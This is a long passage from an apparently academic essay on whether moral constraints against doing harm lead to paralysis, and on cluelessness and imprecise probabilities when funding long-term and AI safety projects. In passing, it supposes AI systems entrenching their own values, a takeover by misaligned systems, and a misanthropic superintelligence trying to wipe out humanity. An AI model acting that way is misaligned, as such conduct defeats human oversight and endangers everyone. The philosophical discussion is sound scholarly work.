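Weakening the constraint hardly helps. With these numbers, staying still is better than driving whenever the weight on doing harm is above 1.05. If the drive caused a million harms and 1,000,050 benefits, staying still would be better at any weight above 1.00005. A weight of two is also low for people who believe in constraints. If it is wrong to kill one person to save five, killing must have a weight of at least five, and at a weight of six the drive has a value of −4,950.

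Nye (2014) reached a similar result earlier, in *Chaos and Constraints*. He imagines a hermit who tends his garden and otherwise stays curled up. Over a lifetime, even this hermit's movements will help cause some disasters, such as tornadoes, and prevent others. If his life causes N deaths that are hard to justify and prevents N others, then staying alive amounts to killing N people to save N people and himself. No constraint worth having permits that, so the hermit must starve or kill himself. Nye, too, takes this to discredit constraints. He relies on chaos theory, which MacAskill and Mogensen consider a distraction, partly because small changes can also have large effects in systems that aren't chaotic.

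Both versions of the argument work even if the constraint allows exceptions. Nye accepts that we may painlessly kill one person to spare billions an agonising death. But everyday acts do not qualify for such an exception, because we can expect them to do about as much harm as good.

### Harms that seem too remote

Lenman, whose paper began the modern debate, thinks agents should ordinarily disregard effects that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foresee" means. If it means being certain of an effect, reckless endangerment would be fine. If it means giving an effect at least some fixed probability, we could press a button whose chance of killing one person is just below that threshold. But anyone about to press it should surely think again on learning that it might kill a million people instead of one. The threshold has to fall as the stakes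 rise, and weighing harms by their probability already has that result.

Charlotte Franziska Unruh (2020) considers a similar defence in her thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*. She suggests that the constraint covers only *proximate* harms, those that follow directly from an act or that the agent could reasonably have foreseen. A driver who hits a pedestrian has done harm, but the driver's parents haven't, even though the accident would not have happened if they had never had a child. Unruh concludes that this restriction doesn't defeat the argument, because people can know that their acts will lead to some serious harms without knowing which. For example, someone who knows that an unknown chemical will eventually turn poisonous has a reason not to tip it into a well, even if she can't tell when it will hurt anyone.

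She may concede too much. Parents can also know that some of their descendants will hurt somebody. If that kind of foresight made a harm proximate, the constraint would again apply to the driver's parents.

Another defence is that other people's free choices break the link between the agent and the harm. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with an arms dealer who could sell weapons to a murderous dictator. The dictator would otherwise buy them elsewhere, so refusing saves nobody, but selling still seems wrong. They infer that people can do harm through the choices of others. Some accounts of doing harm also require every link in the causal chain to meet a special condition, and a long enough chain will probably contain a link that doesn't. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a magician's box containing millions of hidden mechanisms. Pressing a button on the box starts the machinery, and a member of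 the audience ends up dead. However complicated the box is, whoever pressed the button has clearly killed that person.

These cases show that a complicated causal chain or another person's choice doesn't always excuse the agent. But in each case, the agent knows that the act is linked to a definite kind of harm. The dealer knows what the dictator will do with the guns, and the person on stage knows who will die. Tipping the chemical into the well makes drinking from it more dangerous. The driver has no such knowledge about anyone her journey might affect, so she may still have a defence based on who faces more risk.

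### Whether sitting still keeps your hands clean

Staying still can be a way of doing harm, but the argument assumes that a person who sits at home merely allows what follows. In a case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move, and you kill her if you stay where you are.

Bennett's theory of doing and allowing extends the problem to keeping still. Roughly, you make something happen if explaining it requires a fact about you that rules out most of the ways you could have moved, and keeping still rules out nearly all of them. If the course of history depends on whether you keep still, then on this theory you make that history happen, so sitting at home is no better than driving as a way to avoid doing harm.

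MacAskill and Mogensen reply that a whole history can depend on your keeping still even if no single event in it does. Suppose keeping still leads to three events, and each of your other options leads to only two of them, with each pair equally common. Each event would then happen under two-thirds of the alternatives, so none of them depends specifically on your keeping still, though the combination does. They also point out that many philosophers reject Bennett's theory because of its implications for people who stay motionless. If Henry lies daydreaming while dust settles on a circuit and sets off a bomb that kills Bill, the theory implies that Henry killed him, which sounds wrong.

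They admit that they don't know exactly what makes the earthquake case different, so they are not fully confident that the argument requires sitting still. If it doesn't, they expect it to require something almost as bad, such as giving in to every impulse and never forming a plan. Unruh thinks a defender of constraints would gain little by winning this point. If every option does harm, the natural advice is to choose the least harmful one, and that would require people to work on the distant future.

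Another objection starts from a common account of harm, on which an act harms a person only if she would have been better off without it. On this account, an act cannot harm anyone who owes her existence to it. If a trip to the supermarket eventually changes who everyone is, it can harm no one after that point. MacAskill and Mogensen note that many believers in constraints reject this account. They also estimate that it would take hundreds or thousands of years for everyone affected to owe their existence to the trip, and until then it can harm people who would have lived anyway. This seems right, but on that account the argument can count only the harms done in that period, not those across the whole future of civilisation.

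### Harms that nobody intends

The driver doesn't intend any of the deaths. In the blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, Chappell (2021) reports David O'Brien's suggestion that believers in constraints could therefore limit the constraint to harms that a person intends or uses as a means, in line with the *doctrine of double effect*. Harms that she only foresees would count equally with benefits. The total for the drive would then be 1,000 − 1,000 + 50 = +50, so driving to buy milk would be permissible.

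This solution permits running over the person on the path to save five, since the driver in Foot's case doesn't need that person to die. Chappell guesses that most believers in constraints will want to rule this out. Nye's book chapter contains a more awkward case. You can save five patients either by taking the organs of one healthy person or by driving over four people trapped on the road to the medicine. If the constraint covers only intended harm, you should kill the four rather than the one. It is hard to see how avoiding intended harm could justify three extra deaths.

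Nye uses the same method against constraints limited to nearby harms or known victims. In one case, you can stop a dictator from shooting five people either by shooting one innocent person yourself or by pressing a button that sends robots to kill four strangers a computer picks from everyone in the world. If the constraint covered only victims you could identify, you would have to press the button.

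Chappell suspects that distant harms seem exempt because intuitions about constraints mostly track *salience*, or how vivid the harm is. People react strongly to a victim they can see or touch and hardly at all to a statistical death in the year 2400. If salience is no good reason to count a harm for more, he says, constraints against vivid harms may be no better justified than constraints against distant ones. This argument challenges the exemption but doesn't disprove it, since a defender could still show that near and distant harms differ in some respect that matters.

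### Acts that raise nobody's risk

One such difference, which MacAskill and Mogensen consider and reject, is that the driver's journey leaves nobody worse off in expectation. Before she sets out, it is as likely to help any given person as to hurt them, and she gets her milk, so it seems that nobody could reasonably complain. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with Frances Kamm's case of a town that considers buying a special ambulance. Its onboard computer will prevent it from braking for a pedestrian whenever stopping would cause a greater number of patients inside to die. Everyone in town is safer overall with the ambulance, but buying it still seems wrong, apparently for the same reason that it is wrong to run over the person on the path.

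Unruh's defence is a more careful version of the rejected idea. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) explores the view that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when the act does not increase anyone's *ex ante* risk of harm, meaning the risk as judged before the act. The thesis makes the slightly weaker claim that, in such cases, the reason against doing harm is too weak to rule out ordinary behaviour.

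In one of Unruh's examples, a rock is likely to fall from a bridge onto a motorway. Ann replaces it with an identical rock that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If the new rock hits someone, Ann has helped cause the accident. But the motorists already faced the same risk, so her act is very different from putting a rock on an empty bridge.

Unruh's vaccination case is closer to the drive. An officer is running a mass vaccination with vials from a store where some are contaminated. A second store has the same problem, but using it would involve less paperwork. If he switches, different people will fall ill, and he can be almost certain that someone will catch the disease because of him. But nobody's chance of getting a bad vial changes, and switching seems permissible. Unruh allows that the victims might be owed compensation afterwards, but she thinks this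 is a separate question from whether switching is forbidden.

She explains the ambulance case by treating each kind of harm separately. A company that sells a product that raises the risk of one cancer and lowers the risk of another by the same amount still does harm, even if its customers are no less healthy on average. Similarly, the ambulance raises everyone's risk of being run over and makes up for it by getting patients to hospital. An ordinary drive, by contrast, is as likely to prevent any particular distant harm as to cause it. This reply depends on how finely we sort harms into kinds, and a town might insist that all deaths are the same kind of harm. But the distinction isn't ad hoc, since people generally object to risks imposed on them even when they get something in return.

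If Unruh is right, the Dice of Fortuna are a misleading comparison, because MacAskill and Mogensen don't say who would live and who would die. If the dice might save a patient who is already dying or kill a healthy bystander, rolling them endangers the bystander, and Unruh would forbid it. But if chance picks both people from the same crowd and they face the same kind of death, the roll raises nobody's risk, and it is like the officer's choice of store. Buying milk is like this second version. Unruh therefore has a good answer to the paralysis argument for everyday acts, and she can keep the constraint against driving over the person on the path.

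### Living for posterity

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different way out. In their argument against buying milk, the immediate benefit is small and the indirect effects are enormous. The argument doesn't apply in the same way to someone trying to improve the distant future, for instance by preventing an engineered pandemic, because the benefit she aims at may be as large as the harms. So, on their view, a believer in constraints can escape paralysis by devoting her life to such work, but her "every motion must be at the service of posterity."

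MacAskill and Mogensen accept that this way out is extremely demanding. Many people reject consequentialism because they think it is too demanding, and those who take this way out would have to drop that objection, which MacAskill and Mogensen never found convincing. They note that consequentialists and believers in constraints would end up doing much the same things.

In *Summary*, a digest of the working paper, Southan explains that this escape assumes the constraint gives way when benefits outweigh harms by a large enough ratio, and that only tireless work for the long-run future can reliably produce that ratio. In the earlier calculation, harms count double, so benefits must be more than twice the harms. The drive would need more than 950 additional units of benefit.

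One could object that ordinary acts already meet the required ratio. If future lives contain far more good than bad, and the good in every life an act leads to counts in its favor, the act's indirect benefits might greatly exceed its indirect harms. Unruh says in a note that the balance depends on how well future people fare. MacAskill and Mogensen assume that we have no reason to expect either the benefits or the harms to predominate, but they don't give an estimate. Still, if killing has a weight above five, the future would have to be very good for buying milk to meet the ratio.

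The required ratio also means that a person can take this way out only if she knows her project will do much more good than harm in the long run. If DiGiovanni is right about cluelessness, she can't even know that it will do more good than harm. Simply aiming for a longer future doesn't help, because a longer future contains more people who suffer as well as more who flourish. By the argument's standard, someone who helps bring it about has done all the harm in it that she would otherwise have prevented.

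The foundation's deception test shows how much stricter the standard is. The test was worth +100 if it helped and −60 if it backfired. Suppose a success counts as a benefit the foundation confers, a backfire counts as harm it does, and harm gets double weight. The table compares the result with the unweighted figures.

| Chance that the project helps | Harms counted once | Harms counted double |
|---|---|---|
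| 0.5 | +20 | 50 − 60 = −10 |
| 0.3 | −12 | 30 − 84 = −54 |

Counting harms double raises the break-even chance from 0.375 to about 0.545. Funding and declining were incomparable when harms were counted once, so the maximality rule permitted either. Now declining is better on both probability functions, so the foundation must decline.

### Acts and omissions in AI development

MacAskill and Mogensen's examples of long-term work concern pandemics and climate change, so applying their argument to AI development is an inference, though a fairly direct one. A company that doesn't train a model, or trains one and doesn't release it, merely allows what follows. Founding a laboratory, publishing research and campaigning for a pause in AI development are all acts, and whoever does them is responsible for the resulting harms.

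This argument supports caution about AI only when being cautious means holding back from action. Suppose a campaigner persuades a company not to release a model. The company has omitted to do something, but she has travelled, lobbied and changed the course of events. If the pause delays a medical advance, people may die who would have lived. She can't say that the company made the decision, because the case of the arms dealer was meant to show that a person can do harm through other people's choices. The company's engineers aren't exempt either, because ordinary acts such as driving home also change the course of events.

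It can also be unclear what counts as an omission. A company whose deployed system is already hurting its users can't excuse itself by saying that it is leaving the system alone. It is more like the person lying on someone's chest after the earthquake. A rival that declines to help fix the system merely allows the harm. Cases of "letting oneself do harm", in which a person fails to stop a harm that her own earlier act set in motion, fall in between. Unruh discusses whether these count as doing harm, allowing it, or a mixture of the two. A company that has published a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) and does nothing about later misuse seems to be one of these cases.

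Unruh's defence helps AI interventions less than it helps everyday acts such as shopping. It assumes that an act is as likely to prevent a given harm as to cause it. That is reasonable for a trip to the supermarket, because nothing favours either possibility. But the deception test involves complex cluelessness, so the foundation can't make the same assumption about an AI disaster. If the test raises people's risk of dying in such a disaster on one admissible probability function, the foundation can't simply claim that the test endangers nobody. The constraint may therefore still bear on work intended to do good, even if it permits everyday errands.

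Even then, the constraint doesn't forbid every active intervention. Suppose the foundation's evidence also permits a probability function on which the test has a 0.6 chance of helping. With harms counted double, funding is then worth 60 − 48 = +12 on that function, but its value is still negative on the other two. Funding and declining are incomparable again, so the maximality rule permits both. A constraint combined with this rule forbids an intervention only when declining comes out ahead on every admissible function. Oddly, the combination may therefore permit an intervention that nobody understands and forbid a better understood one. Although funding is permitted here, the project still fails the robustness screen because it comes out worse than the default on some functions.

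Constraints on harming are less of an obstacle to interventions that consist of holding back. If a company that would by default release a dangerous model decides not to, the constraint counts in favour of its decision. A law that forced the company to withhold the model would be an act by the legislators, who would be responsible for its indirect harms. On a constraint-based view, whether keeping a model off the market is permissible can thus depend on who does it, even if the consequences are identical.

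## The case that some AI interventions do pass

Impartial altruists have reason to ask whether anyone can know that an AI project will do more good than harm. People who believe in moral constraints and hope to escape paralysis by working for future generations have just as much reason to ask. Those who think we can know this disagree about how. Some hold that a person with thin and conflicting evidence should still settle on a single estimate and act on it. Others hold that the evidence about AI is good enough that every reasonable estimate favours certain projects.

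### One best estimate

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics DiGiovanni answers, accepts that we are as ignorant of the long run as Greaves and Mogensen say, but denies that a set of probability functions is a good way to represent this ignorance. Someone who says that the chance of rain tomorrow could be 0.05 or 0.7 usually finds one of those figures more reasonable than the other. Such a set leaves out that information, so a single function can prevent us from ranking one option above another even when all the other functions support that ranking.

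Lewis also points to a problem called *belief inertia*. Suppose a person knows nothing about a coin's bias, so her representor includes every kind of prior about it. She flips the coin 100 times and gets 90 heads. A function that started by treating every bias as equally likely now puts the chance of heads on the next flip at about 0.89. One that started with a prior equivalent to a thousand observed tails puts it at about 0.08. However many times she flips the coin, some function in her original set will have barely changed, so her range never narrows. A foundation with similarly unresponsive functions in its representor could read any number of studies of its deception test without learning whether to fund it. It could exclude those functions, but Lewis thinks that doing so just because they are unresponsive would be ad hoc.

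Lewis would rather keep a single probability estimate and ask how easily it would change. He calls an estimate *resilient* if further thought would hardly change it, and *fragile* if further thought probably would. Nobody will work out whether helping the old lady across the road leads to a better twenty-second century, so an estimate of 50% is resilient, and there is no point in dwelling on it. For Lewis, complex cluelessness means having a fragile estimate on an important question that investigation might help to answer.

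Suppose the foundation's best estimate is that the deception test has a 0.42 chance of helping. Funding it is then worth 0.42 × 100 − 0.58 × 60 = +7.2, so the foundation should fund it if it has to decide today. But suppose a study would move the estimate to 0.54 or 0.30, with equal probability. At 0.54, funding is worth +26.4, and at 0.30 the foundation would decline and get 0. Studying first is therefore worth 13.2 on average, which is 6 more than funding the test now, so the foundation should be willing to give up as much as 6 units of value for the study. Lewis thinks effective altruists have mistakenly measured the effects that are easy to measure ever more carefully while guessing at the ones that matter most.

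Michael Dickens comes to a similar view in a 2026 reply to DiGiovanni. He thinks people should act as if they could produce an exact probability after enough thought, though he doesn't claim that they already have one in mind. One of DiGiovanni's examples is an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which nearly 34,000 people had signed. Suppose someone who has no clue whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of extinction learns that the letter now has 40,000 signatures. DiGiovanni thinks she should still have no clue, because such a small piece of evidence can't settle a question she didn't know how to weigh. Dickens replies that if the number grew faster than he expected, he has learned something. His opinion might still waver, but only because each minute of thought changes it more than 6,000 extra signatures do.

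Dickens also argues that a judgment need not be arbitrary just because nobody can state the grounds for it. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, and the evidence they could cite seems too weak to explain how often they are right. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Chappell (2026) similarly distinguishes how to arrive at a probability from which probability the evidence supports. He argues that the evidence may support an exact probability even if we have no general method for finding it.

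*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026) tries to satisfy DiGiovanni's normative premise outright. It treats unawareness as a shortage of computing power, so that a person hasn't finished working out what her own model of the world implies. It assumes that a rational person can't predict whether more reflection would raise or lower her estimate. On the usual reading of that assumption, her current estimate is also her expectation of the estimate she would end up with, which gives her the expectation about her idealised self's verdict that DiGiovanni asks for. But the argument only works if she starts with a single estimate. Someone who has suspended judgment also can't predict which way more reflection would move her, and that inability doesn't supply the missing estimate.

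DiGiovanni agrees that a justification needn't be formal. He objects that the foundation has no more reason to choose 0.42 than 0.35, and those figures fall on either side of the break-even chance of 0.375. The comparison with mathematics doesn't answer this objection, because mathematicians eventually learn from proofs which of their hunches were right and so have some grounds for trusting the next one, whereas nobody has ever been able to check a hunch about the total consequences of a safety project. Still, belief inertia is a real difficulty for representors, and rejecting exact numbers doesn't solve it.

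If Lewis and Dickens are right, the foundation has an answer, but its project may still not be robustly good. Another funder with the same evidence might settle on a probability of 0.35, which makes the project worth 35 − 39 = −4, and decline. Chappell accepts that reasonable people can disagree on hard questions, depending on the details of their epistemic position. If both funders are reasonable, both of their probability functions belong in P, and the project fails the screen even though the foundation is right to fund it. On the orthodox view, the project passes only if the evidence permits the same single function for everyone, which is a much stronger claim than that each person should have one.

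### A representor that leaves out backfire

Greaves and MacAskill defend *strong longtermism*, roughly the view that the far future matters most in our most important decisions. They consider the objection that imprecise probabilities undermine it, and reply that the relevant range of probabilities isn't so wide. They think no reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation.

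That is one life per $100,000. GiveWell's figure for bednets is $4,500 per life saved, so Greaves and MacAskill are claiming that AI work is at least about a twentieth as good as bednets on every reasonable function. This sounds modest, since a catastrophe could prevent an immense number of people from ever living.

But the size of the future can't show whether the spending helps. Let N be the number of future lives at stake, h the chance that $100 prevents a catastrophe, and b the chance that it causes one. The expected number of lives saved is

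(h − b) × N.

If N is a hundred trillion, $100 saves 0.001 lives when h exceeds b by only one part in a hundred thousand trillion. But if b exceeds h by one part in a trillion, the same $100 loses 100 lives. The larger N is, the more a slight tendency to backfire matters. Greaves and MacAskill are therefore in effect claiming that, on every reasonable function, AI work is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

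It would be odd, though consistent, to rule out functions that give small positive values while admitting some that give negative ones. Suppose one function in a representor values the work at +10 lives and another at −10. Someone who finds both reasonable should presumably also find a mixture of them reasonable, and an even mixture gives 0. So anyone who allows mixtures and thinks some reasonable functions give the work positive value can exclude 0 only by excluding every negative value too.

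It is natural to expect h > b for many projects, because the people who do the work are trying to reduce the risk and can change course if they see it going wrong. Greaves and MacAskill also discuss some of the ways AI work could go badly. But their claim covers every reasonable function. To exclude every function on which the deception test encourages dangerous releases more often than it stops them, we would need to know a good deal about how companies make release decisions. The claim would be easier to defend for a project that gives companies no excuse for a dangerous release.

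Greaves and MacAskill also deny that unawareness makes matters worse in principle. According to DiGiovanni, they think we lack information under both unawareness and ordinary uncertainty, and can still make tradeoffs between the possibilities in either case. He replies that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least say exactly which outcomes we are trading off, as a gambler can at roulette.

### Effects that do not fade

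A defender of AI work can also argue that we only have to predict a short part of the future. A 2023 model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney helps explain why this would matter. In simplified form, it starts with a state of the world that an intervention aims at, such as a surviving human civilisation. Let v be how much better that state is than the alternative, per year, and let p be how much the intervention raises the probability that the world is in that state at some early date.

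Later events can wipe out the difference. A civilisation that the intervention saves may be destroyed a few centuries afterwards by something else, or the world may recover from a disaster that the intervention failed to prevent. Let r be the combined yearly rate of events of both kinds. After t years, the difference the intervention makes to the probability has fallen from p to p × e^(−rt). If v stays the same from year to year, adding up the value over all future years gives

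p × v ÷ r.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that p × v is 1 unit per year. The intervention is worth 100 units in total if r is 1% a year, and 10,000 if r is 0.01%. Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space, so that the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time. In the simplest version, the total is proportional to 1 ÷ r⁴, so the same fall in r multiplies it by a hundred million instead of a hundred.

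For most of history r has presumably been high for nearly everything anyone tried to achieve, because wars, migrations and new ideas kept overturning it. A lock-in event would change that. If advanced AI lets some group, or the AI systems themselves, entrench their values within twenty years, r will be close to zero after that for whichever values win. In that case, a donor who wants to affect the year 1,000,000 has to predict how her grant affects the next two decades and judge which of the possible outcomes is best, but she doesn't have to trace its effects through all the years in between.

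DiGiovanni considers this one of the strongest strategies in theory, but he doubts that it has either outcome or implementation robustness. We describe the possible lasting states too coarsely to rank them. Nobody has ever shaped the values of a superintelligent system, and a project that aims at one lock-in may cause another. For instance, helping the United States win a race for advanced AI might entrench liberal democratic values but also make a takeover by misaligned systems more likely.

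Tarsney's formula supports this, because the rate r affects only the size of the result, while its sign depends on p and v. If the donor has misjudged which state is better, or her grant makes the better state less likely, lock-in makes her mistake permanent. For the same reason, DiGiovanni rejects the argument that the donor may as well bet on lock-in because her efforts make no difference if the future turns out to be too chaotic. That argument doesn't address her worry that she might help to lock in something worse.

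An imminent lock-in would still improve the donor's position. Policy analysts try to predict things like how companies and governments will respond to a grant over twenty years, even if they do it badly, and she can collect evidence on the question. The lock-in argument is therefore strongest as an answer to doubts about implementation, and helps much less in showing which of the lasting futures is best.

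### Money pumps and mystery bags

Some philosophers argue that incomparability is irrational, whatever its source. Johan Gustafsson defended a money-pump argument for this view in 2022. A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves a person worse off than if she had not traded, even though her preferences permit each trade.

Suppose someone has promised the foundation a bonus worth one unit if it funds the deception test. On the foundation's original pair of probability functions, funding with the bonus is worth +21 or −11, and declining is worth 0 on both. These options are incomparable, so the maximality rule allows the foundation to switch from funding to declining. Later, it can fund the test without the bonus, which is worth +20 or −12. That is also incomparable with declining, so it may switch again. The foundation is then funding the same test without the bonus, which leaves it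 one unit worse off on both functions, even though the rule allowed both switches.

DiGiovanni replies that the argument assumes *decision-tree separability*, the principle that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead, not on those already turned down. A foundation that rejects this principle can remember that it once had the bonus and refuse to settle for the same project without it. That seems sensible enough, although a defender of separability will ask why a past offer should matter to a choice about the future. Gustafsson himself doesn't treat the argument as beyond dispute. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) note that money-pump arguments against incomparability need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

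Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) raises a different puzzle. You like an Alpine holiday and a beach holiday in such different ways that neither is better for you, even with $20 added to one of them. A coin toss has determined which ticket is in which of two bags, and the bag on the right also contains $20. It seems obvious that you should take the bag on the right, since it offers the same chance of each holiday plus $20. Yet you know that if you looked inside both bags, you would not prefer its contents to those of the other. If you may defer to the preferences you would have with full information, you may take the bag without the money. A critic of incomparability can blame the puzzle on the assumption that the holidays are incomparable.

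In *Share the Sugar* (2024), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears give a version with more than one person. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and would still be incomparable if the artist earned $1,000 more. A fair coin will determine the lives of two people, and you can choose between two lotteries.

| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
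|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Artist | Banker | Better-paid artist | Banker |
| Second person | Banker | Artist | Better-paid artist | Banker |

Lottery 1 gives each of two people an even chance of being an artist or a banker. Lottery 2 gives each of them an even chance of being a banker or a better-paid artist. Since Lottery 2 offers both people a better prospect, it seems better overall. Tarsney and his co-authors call the principle behind this step *Personal Good*.

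Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker. Lottery 2 produces either two slightly better-paid artists or two bankers. If the two lives are incomparable, then one of each is incomparable with two bankers and with two slightly better-paid artists. So no possible result of Lottery 2 is better than any possible result of Lottery 1. According to a principle called *Negative Dominance*, one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible results is better than at least one of the other's. So Lottery 2 is not better, which contradicts what Personal Good implies. Anyone who keeps both principles must therefore accept that the two lives are comparable.

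Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance, and they have a good counterexample. You can take a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, or gamble on its terms, with an even chance of $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the fixed offer is better in both respects, and if you value money and holidays in proportion to their amounts, you should presumably prefer it. But you might not prefer it to either package the gamble could give you.

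They also show that deferring to an informed version of yourself can't be right in general. Suppose one ticket pays a little extra if a coin lands heads, and another pays the same extra if it lands tails. You know you will prefer one of them after the toss, but you should still be indifferent between them beforehand.

Tarsney and colleagues think that rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural move for someone committed to incomparability. Harvey Lederman shows that such a person can keep Negative Dominance by giving up Independence instead, the standard axiom that if one lottery is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery. DiGiovanni's own answer is that principles of deference don't establish which act has the better expected consequences, so they provide no impartial reason to choose the act they favor.

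These puzzles also differ from the foundation's problem. Hare's bags and the two lotteries have known odds, and the incomparability comes from the values of the results, whereas the foundation doesn't know the odds. In the table of two probability functions, every result had an exact value, and funding and declining were still incomparable. So even a complete ranking of outcomes wouldn't help the foundation rank its options. The money pump does apply to incomparability from any source, but it doesn't determine which option the foundation should rank higher. A foundation that consistently ranked declining above funding would be just as safe from the pump as one that did the opposite.

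### Where the obvious cases stop

Some comparisons of total consequences look easy. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) imagines a train that stops first at easy choices and then at harder ones, until it enters a country where people's impartial preferences are no better justified than the opposite preferences. Nobody tells the passengers when they cross the border, so they have to decide for themselves when to get off.

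The first case is a button that would certainly make humanity vanish. Someone who thinks extinction would be bad overall should judge that pressing it would be bad, because she has no reason to doubt that it would cause extinction. The next case is preventing a misanthropic superintelligent AI from trying to wipe out humanity. Prevention could backfire, because the attempt might fail and lead the survivors to guard more carefully against later threats. Buhler compares this to forest fires, where putting out every small fire can make later ones worse. The chance of such a failed attempt seems negligible with a superintelligence, but it grows as the attackers get weaker, from a group of the world's best bioengineers to the leaders of all the nuclear states.

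A later case is stopping an American president from launching a nuclear attack on Russia. Some people would probably survive the attack and rebuild, perhaps more wisely, and the losses would fall mainly on one country, with unclear effects on later risks. Milder acts follow, such as persuading the American government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Rivals might see this as a threat, and it might divert attention from AI. Buhler suggests that the first case real people face may be whether to try to get the government to take the risk of nuclear extinction more seriously. General community building for AI safety comes later still, after an unknown number of other cases.

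Buhler accepts that DiGiovanni never meant to deny the easy cases. He uses the train to argue that once DiGiovanni admits them, he needs to explain why the border comes before every choice anyone actually faces. This usefully puts the burden on DiGiovanni, though Buhler doesn't identify a realistic choice that falls before the border. One character in the story always gets off well before the first realistic choice, and admits that she can't say exactly where she should get off.

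A commenter on Buhler's story objects that the button is an easy case only because its description includes its long-run result. If the button instead had a label saying what it did, and the label might be wrong, we would have to work out the consequences ourselves. Buhler offers the superintelligence as a case where the result isn't guaranteed but the uncertainty is still manageable. The commenter grants that this may work, but only because we think we have some idea of the expected value there, which DiGiovanni denies we have in real cases. The objection weakens the inference from the button to AI policy, but it doesn't settle how well we need to know the expected value.

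Richard Ngo argues that everyday choices also involve rough models and possibilities that nobody has thought of, yet we aren't clueless about those choices. DiGiovanni answers with the test he applied to the commuter, which is whether the result depends on arbitrary details. Dickens doubts that anyone can tell when it does. Someone eating a sandwich assumes that she isn't overlooking some way it could kill her, but she can't use her model to limit what she has overlooked, because the model leaves it out. She can point to past sandwiches that didn't kill her, but she has to assume that this one is relevantly similar. Dickens thinks that if we allow her that assumption, we can't rule out weaker inferences of the same kind about the far future.

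DiGiovanni replies that he never claimed a difference in kind. In his view, the evidence about sandwiches is strong enough to hold up under any reasonable way of filling in the gaps, unlike the evidence about the total consequences of AI work. This answers the objection that his argument would also rule out eating lunch. But if the difference is one of degree, the evidence for an AI project could in principle be strong enough too, and whether it is depends on the project.

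Chappell thinks we can judge at least one real choice despite its unknown long-run effects. He argues that starting a nuclear war would be worse in expectation than not starting one, and that we should be more confident of this than of DiGiovanni's premises taken together. He supports this with *Value Correlation*, his principle that acts with good visible effects are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. He allows many exceptions and treats the principle as a starting point, much like the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

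A critic who commented on the post invents an "Anti-Richard", after Chappell's first name, who has weighed the same considerations and judges that a nuclear war would be good on balance, perhaps because the survivors would be more careful or because aliens with better values would inherit the space humanity would have filled. The critic asks why we should trust Chappell's judgment over Anti-Richard's. Chappell answers that we could ask the same about any basic judgment, including that suffering is bad, and that we can only settle such questions by deciding which claim is more credible. The critic replies that we have more reason to trust judgments that evolution has tested, such as the judgment that jumping off cliffs is dangerous, than opinions about the next billion years, which have had no such test.

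The critic is right that people's shared horror of nuclear war could come entirely from its immediate effects. But Anti-Richard's view looks unreasonable to most people, and the robustness screen counts only reasonable probability functions. If we exclude his, preventing a nuclear war passes as far as probabilities are concerned, and an AI project with an equally direct link to an equally plain catastrophe might pass too. The deception test has no such link, and a reasonable person can think, without appealing to aliens, that it would encourage dangerous releases.

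Chappell's case against nuclear war, Greaves and MacAskill's narrow representor, and the argument from lock-in could therefore each show that an intervention meets the screen's requirement that all the probability functions agree, though it would still have to satisfy every serious moral view. The defence of precise estimates and the money pump are arguments against that requirement. If they are right, a funder should act on her own ranking even when another reasonable person's probabilities reverse it. She could accept both arguments and still agree that nothing she funds is robustly good.

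## Weaker rules that still weigh every consequence

A funder who can't find a robustly good project still has to choose something. Even if some projects pass, she may want a better standard, because the robustness screen compares each project only with the default. DiGiovanni doubts that this is the right comparison, because a project that passes isn't always better than one that fails. Suppose there are two probability functions. The default is worth 0 on both, project A is worth 1 on both, and project B is worth 10 on the first and −10 on the second. A passes and B fails, but the maximality rule doesn't rank A above B.

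The screen also favours whatever would happen anyway. If the foundation already funds either A or B and would keep funding it, that option is the default, and switching to the other fails the screen.

Several proposals would let a funder choose between A and B without treating one probability function as correct. They still count every effect a project has, however remote.

### Good enough in most futures

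Policy analysts often plan for futures to which they can't assign reliable probabilities, a situation they call *deep uncertainty*. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a set of tools for this, called robust decision making. The tools go with a norm called *robust satisficing* (satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough). In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) recommend first deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

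*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, uses flood protection to explain the method. Analysts assess how each proposed flood wall would perform across many plausible futures. They might compare the walls by how likely each is to let water through, or by *regret*, which is how far a wall falls short of the best wall for a given future. The results may suggest new designs or show which differences between futures matter for the choice. They then revise their lists of walls and futures and repeat the exercise until they understand the tradeoffs.

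We can apply the norm to the two projects by treating each probability function as a scenario. If anything no worse than the default is good enough, A meets the standard under both functions and B under only one, so the norm favours A. If only a gain of 5 is good enough, A meets the standard under neither function and B under one, so the norm favours B.

A city can set its standard by asking how much flooding it could tolerate, but it is much harder to say what would be good enough for the whole future. In DiGiovanni's four-future model of AI safety research, the research is better than inaction in three of the six cases he worked out and worse in the other three. If "good enough" means no worse than inaction, then inaction meets the standard in all six cases and the research in three. If it means a gain of at least 0.0005, the research still meets it in three cases, but inaction never does.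 So the choice between them depends on whether the threshold is above zero.

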